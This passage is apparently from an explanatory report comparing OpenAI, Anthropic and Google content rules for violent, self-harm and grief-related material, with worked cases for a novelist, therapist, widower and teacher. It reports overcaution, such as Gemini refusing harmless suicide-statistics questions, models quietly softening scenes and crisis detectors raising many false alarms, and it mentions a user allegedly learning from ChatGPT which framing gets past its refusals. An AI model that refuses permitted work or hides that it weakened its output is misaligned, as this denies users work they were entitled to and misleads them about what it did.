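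OpenAI treats gore as sensitive content, which a model may produce in appropriate contexts such as fiction or history. Its rule on self-harm is much stricter. OpenAI (2025) told its models never to encourage or enable self-harm, and no user or developer can switch that rule off. Strong indirect signs of intent count as much as an open statement. For example, if a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope, the model should express concern and suggest help. Naming a hardware store would break the rule.

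Another rule is that a model should translate, summarise or correct disturbing text that a user supplies, even if it would not write such text itself, as long as it adds no new dangerous detail. OpenAI reasons that this adds little risk because the user already has the text. Under this rule, a model could have summarised violent scripts for the comics writer who complained on Adobe's forum, and it can translate a perpetrator's order for a teacher.

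OpenAI also lets a model quote extremist propaganda for teaching if the model labels the quotation and explains the harm. But in OpenAI's example of a good answer, the model attributes an antisemitic slogan only to "an antisemitic propaganda leaflet (1930s)". A history teacher would need to know which leaflet it was and where the original is. The answer meets OpenAI's standard for hateful content but not the memorial educators' standard for evidence.

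### Context and the user's own choice

The largest addition in the 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec covers how a model should use what it knows about a person. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, explains that a model shouldn't use a memory just because it has one, or treat a single request as a lasting preference. If a user once asked for a gory scene, for example, the model shouldn't assume they want gore in every later story. It should also distinguish what the user told it from what it inferred, and never let an inferred preference override an explicit instruction.

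Under the revision, users should never have to wonder whether they would have had a better answer without personalisation. Softening can easily break that rule. Suppose a novelist once told the model about a bout of depression, and the model now makes every murder scene gentler without saying so. The novelist has no way to know why the scenes are weak. If the novelist asks, the model should explain fully and correctly how it used the memory.

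OpenAI wants its models to help people reflect without deciding for them. In an example Mowshowitz quotes, a model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't act as if the user had already decided against sending it. A model could tell a widower that an imagined conversation with his wife may leave him feeling worse this evening, and let him choose.

According to Newsroom America, the revision also defines care partly as following relevant professional norms. This could matter a great deal in exposure therapy, where the norm is to hold back the comfort a kind stranger would offer, so a model that equated care with warmth would get the exercise wrong.

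In March 2026, OpenAI said its examples often sit near an important decision boundary, but Mowshowitz finds many of the new ones too easy. Some do involve real doubt, since the user who asks about the rope might only want to tie down a load for moving house. A harder example would combine two of the situations this report covers, such as a writer who is three hours into a scene about a hanging, mentions having lost a job, and asks what kind of rope the character would buy. Publishing an answer to that one would be useful because reasonable people would disagree about it.

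Written rules also describe what a company aims for. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin and Cornelißen both report.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. Its January 2026 constitution lists forms of excessive caution it wants Claude to avoid, including refusing to engage with fiction, moralising when nobody asked, and assuming bad intent on thin evidence. Anthropic accepts that a realistic crime scene in fiction can contain information someone could misuse, and expects Claude to weigh that risk against the value of the creative work.

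Under the constitution, Claude should also be open about holding something back, and should not present weaker work as its best. The constitution also lets users ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk. This could help a patient practising exposure at home.

Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app are stricter as written. They rule out sensational, shocking or gratuitous violence, whether real or fictional, although Google says it takes artistic, educational and documentary purposes into account. Horror is meant to shock, so a horror writer depends almost entirely on the exception for artistic purposes.

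### Rules for teenagers

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, models should put teenagers' safety first, even when that conflicts with other goals, and encourage them to turn to people they trust offline. Models should take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, graphic content and romantic or sexualised role-play. When talking to teenagers, they should be "neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults".

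When OpenAI introduced these principles, it was starting to use a model that predicts a user's age. If the prediction is uncertain, the user gets the teenage version, which adults can leave by verifying their age. An adult novelist may therefore get a milder scene. Verifying their age means giving up some privacy and a few minutes, which seems fair if it protects children. It is less fair to someone who has no identity document to hand, or who doesn't know that the age setting made the scene milder.

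Other companies treat minors differently. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults, but tells Claude not to assume that someone is a child on weak evidence. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025. That change ends long private role-play for minors, where the case for caution is strongest, but still allows them other kinds of fiction.

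"Graphic content" covers both a role-play about torture and a survivor's account of it. A sixteen-year-old who asks about a massacre for homework needs a plain account of who killed whom. The model can take extra care by leaving out detailed descriptions of wounds and suggesting that the student talk to their teacher, without making the history vague.

### Seven possible responses

A model can do more than write the scene or refuse it. The table lists the drawbacks of each option for an honest person. These are judgements, since nobody has compared all seven options in one experiment.

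| Response | What it costs an honest person | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Perhaps more distress than they expected | A clear request with no sign of danger |
| Answer without operational detail | A little accuracy | A method that would work in real life |
| One clarifying question | An extra message, and annoyance if the answer was already there | Two readings that need different texts |
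| Adjustable intensity | Some time, and a weak first draft if the model starts too low | A person who doesn't yet know how much they want |
| A check during the task | A broken mood, or relief that spoils an exposure | Long role-play, or practice alone |
| A pause | Lost momentum, and perhaps a sense of having failed | A person who can no longer follow what is happening |
| Referral to a person or service | Delay, and a feeling of being sent away | Immediate danger, or a need for assessment |

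Of these responses, a clarifying question is the easiest to misuse. In its 2025 text, OpenAI forbids its models from asking about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. If someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model should calculate it without asking whether they plan to build the bomb. It should refuse if the user has already said they want to build it.

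This rule makes sense because asking about intent stops only people who admit to bad intentions, either because they are honest or because they don't think of a lie in time. People can also learn from being asked which answer the model will accept, as the Raine family alleges Adam did from ChatGPT. Honest people have to justify themselves to a machine that can't check what they tell it.

A better question is one whose answer changes what the model writes. For example, asking "Should she know who he is before he opens the door?" helps a novelist but is no use to someone pretending to be one. The 2026 revision encourages questions of this kind. Cornelißen reports that when something is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. Stating the assumption is often quicker. The model can write the scene and mention that it kept the victim conscious to the end, which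 the novelist can correct in one line. Mowshowitz notes that a model can also cover several readings of an ambiguous request at once, for example by drafting two versions of a paragraph.

Adjustable intensity suits readers of horror because the best level of fear differs from person to person. The model should start at the level the person asked for, since always starting with a mild version is another way of softening the content. In exposure therapy, adjustable intensity can do harm. A patient who can lower the intensity whenever fear rises has a new way to escape the fear, and may credit that control when nothing bad happens. Clinicians avoid this by agreeing on the steps beforehand and changing them between exercises.

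### What content warnings do

A warning can have a drawback even though the person still gets everything they asked for. In a 2023 meta-analysis of 12 studies, Victoria Bridgland, Payton Jones and Benjamin Bellet found that trigger warnings and similar notes made people more anxious before they saw the material. The warnings did not make people less distressed by it afterwards, and had no effect on how well they understood it.

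Warnings also didn't reliably lead people to avoid the material, and in some circumstances they made people more likely to choose it. A later diary study by Bridgland's group at Flinders University in Australia followed young adults outside the laboratory for a week. Nearly 90 percent of those who came across a trigger warning said they had looked at the content anyway, often out of curiosity. In Kimble and colleagues' study of *The Bluest Eye*, most students also kept reading when they could have switched.

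A warning doesn't prepare most people emotionally, and it seldom turns them away. It also does little harm, because the extra anxiety beforehand is usually small and brief. These are averages, but a few people may use a warning well, for instance by leaving a passage until a friend is at home. The studies mostly used material that someone else had chosen. A warning adds nothing for a novelist who has just asked for a scene with a killing, because they already know it is coming.

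The findings suggest that a company can't protect a vulnerable reader just by putting a warning above a frightening scene. The warning probably won't stop someone who is thinking about suicide from reading the scene, or make it any safer for them. A warning is more useful when the material differs from what the person would expect, such as when a request for a family history turns up a photograph of a hanging. The model can then describe the photograph and ask whether to show it.

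### How people decide to stop

Therapists and horror designers both set the rules for stopping before anyone is frightened. At Blackout, a New York haunted house that people entered alone, visitors signed a waiver and learned a safe word that ended the show. Players of tabletop role-playing games use a gentler tool, the X-card, which the designer John Stavropoulos introduced. Anyone at the table can tap the card without explaining why, and the group drops whatever has just come up and continues the game.

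These tools work well for entertainment, where nobody is worse off for skipping a scene, but badly for exposure therapy, where the urge to tap the card is often what the patient came to therapy to resist. An exposure therapist lets patients stop, since they can't be forced to continue, but tries to make the exercise easier first. When a patient retelling a trauma gets so caught up in the memory that they lose touch with the room, the therapist may ask them to open their eyes or switch to the past tense, so that they can keep facing the memory at an intensity they can benefit from.

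A high distress rating alone doesn't call for any of this, so a model that checks on someone should ask about more than the rating. Asking "What's happening now?" helps the model tell whether the person can follow the exercise, and keeps them in it, while saying "Are you okay? You're safe" gives them the reassurance they are trying to do without.

A text-only model lacks most of what a therapist uses to make this decision. It can't see a patient holding their breath or hear their voice go flat. If the person doesn't reply for ten minutes, the model can't tell whether they are crying, making tea or in danger. Unlike Shear's therapists, it usually can't phone the next day. A voice or video connection would supply some of the missing signs, but the model could misread them.

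OpenAI's rules for video tell its models to wait for enough signal that danger is imminent before speaking up, which is a sensible principle for uncertain cases. In one example, a user leaves a pan on a lit stove and walks out of view, and the model should stay silent until dark smoke rises from the pan. By the same principle, a model should not interrupt because someone feels fear during an exposure exercise or cries while writing a letter to a dead wife, since these reactions are part of what the person set out to do. It should speak up if the person says something that points to danger in their own life tonight, such as that they have pills on the table.

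Planning can make up for some of what a model can't see. Before a long exercise, the model and the person can agree on how the exercise will end, what word will stop it, and who the person could call afterwards. The person may ignore the plan, but the model can still compare their behaviour with it.

### Testing whether models recognise a crisis

A stopping rule is useful only if the model can recognise the danger. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent. That reduction is relative, so if 20 in 100 replies fell short before, 4 to 7 still would. OpenAI set the standard itself, and the reduction doesn't show how many people the model interrupted needlessly.

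Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and colleagues looked for both kinds of mistake in 2025. Clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide by how risky a direct answer would be, and the researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions and never directly answered the very-high-risk ones. They were inconsistent on the questions in between, and sometimes gave direct answers that clinicians considered risky. Gemini was more cautious and often declined even harmless questions about statistics. The models tested are now old, and a single question is much easier to judge than a long conversation.

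VERA-MH, a test from the American mental health company Spring Health, evaluates chatbots over whole conversations. One AI model simulates people at different levels of suicide risk, and another scores the chatbot on whether it notices the risk, asks about it and guides the person towards human help. In a validation study, the AI judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus about as closely as the clinicians agreed with one another, which makes its scores more trustworthy than those in the study of interrupted therapy by Suhas and colleagues. But the simulated people come to talk about their mental health, so the test doesn't measure whether a chatbot also gives crisis numbers to people who are just writing horror.

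False alarms are bound to be common because real danger is rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose the same share of conversations about frightening material involve real danger, or 15 in 10,000. A detector that catches 90 percent of those 15 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest would flag 13 or 14 conversations that involve real danger and about 500 that don't, so only about one flag in 38 would be correct.

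The response to a single weak flag should be small, such as one direct question the model asks in its own voice. This would delay about 500 people by a few seconds and still give most of the people in danger a chance to talk. If the model ended the conversation at every flag, those 500 people would lose their scene or exercise.

Repeated flags justify a stronger response. With the same detector, two independent flags would be right about a third of the time, and three about 90 percent. But flags are rarely independent. A novel about suicide can set off a filter a hundred times for the same harmless reason. Flags on messages about the user's own life, over several weeks and in different words, are much stronger evidence. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI had such evidence.

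### The novelist

The novelist asked for a killing narrated by the victim, without relief. A model should write all of it, with the victim conscious, the door locked and no rescue or morning after. It doesn't need to add a warning or ask why the novelist wants the scene. A stabbing scene loses almost nothing if the model leaves out operational detail. The model is most likely to fail by adding a comforting last thought out of habit, so it should check its draft for one before sending it.

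If the novelist were fifteen, the model would take more care with graphic content under OpenAI's rules for teenagers. It could keep the locked door and the victim's thoughts, describe the wounds less closely, and tell the writer it had done so. It should also decline to turn the scene into a long role-play in which it plays the killer. Refusing the story altogether would be hard to defend, since teenagers can borrow novels about murder from a school library.

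### The therapist

In a clinical tool whose operator checks who its users are, the model should give the therapist the full ten-step hierarchy and the script for the hardest step, with no comforting ending. It can improve the script by asking what the patient believes would happen after the act, because some mothers most dread prison, while others most dread the thought that they had wanted to do it. The therapist can then correct the steps, particularly their difficulty.

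Suppose instead that the mother asks for the script herself, late at night, and has no therapist. Nobody has assessed her or ruled out postpartum psychosis, and nobody will notice if she uses a recording of it to punish herself. A model can explain how exposure works, help her write down her fears for a specialist, and perhaps suggest a small first step, such as writing the word "knife". It should not write the stabbing script for now, and it should tell her why.

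That answer may leave her waiting months for a therapist, who may then avoid exposure anyway. If she had already done the earlier steps with a clinician and the script was agreed homework, writing it would be better, even though the model couldn't verify her account.

### The widower

The widower wants an imagined last conversation with his wife, including what he failed to say in hospital. The model can ask whether he wants to write her replies himself or have it draft them. It can mention that patients in grief treatment speak both parts, and leave the choice to him. It should let him reach the part about the hospital before it offers any comfort. If he writes that he is crying, it can ask what he wants to tell her next. The imagined conversation should have an ending, and afterwards the model can ask what he noticed and what he is doing for the rest of the evening.

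If he writes that he has pills on the table and means to join his wife, the model should stop speaking as her at once, because any reply in her voice could sound like an invitation. In its own voice, it should ask whether he has taken any, urge him to call the emergency services or a crisis line, and ask whether his daughter can come and sit with him. It should keep answering while he does this, because giving him a phone number and ending the conversation would leave him alone with the pills. It shouldn't return to the exercise that night, even if he writes a minute later that he was only speaking as a character.

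### The teacher

A teacher wants to show sixteen-year-old students a perpetrator's written order beside a survivor's testimony. A model should find or translate both, keep the order's euphemisms and explain what they meant, and link each document to the archive that holds it. It should mark any word whose translation is uncertain. The lesson needs time at the end for students to talk, but it doesn't need a photograph of bodies or an uplifting final paragraph.

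If the killers left no survivors from the village, or none who recorded what they saw, the model should decline to write a moving testimony in the voice of a girl who hid in a barn. This holds even if the teacher plans to label it as fiction, because students would probably remember the girl's story but forget that it was invented. The model can instead look for an account by a witness from a neighbouring village, a statement from a later trial or a list of the dead, and make clear what each one is. The class could then discuss why the order survived when the villagers' own accounts did not.
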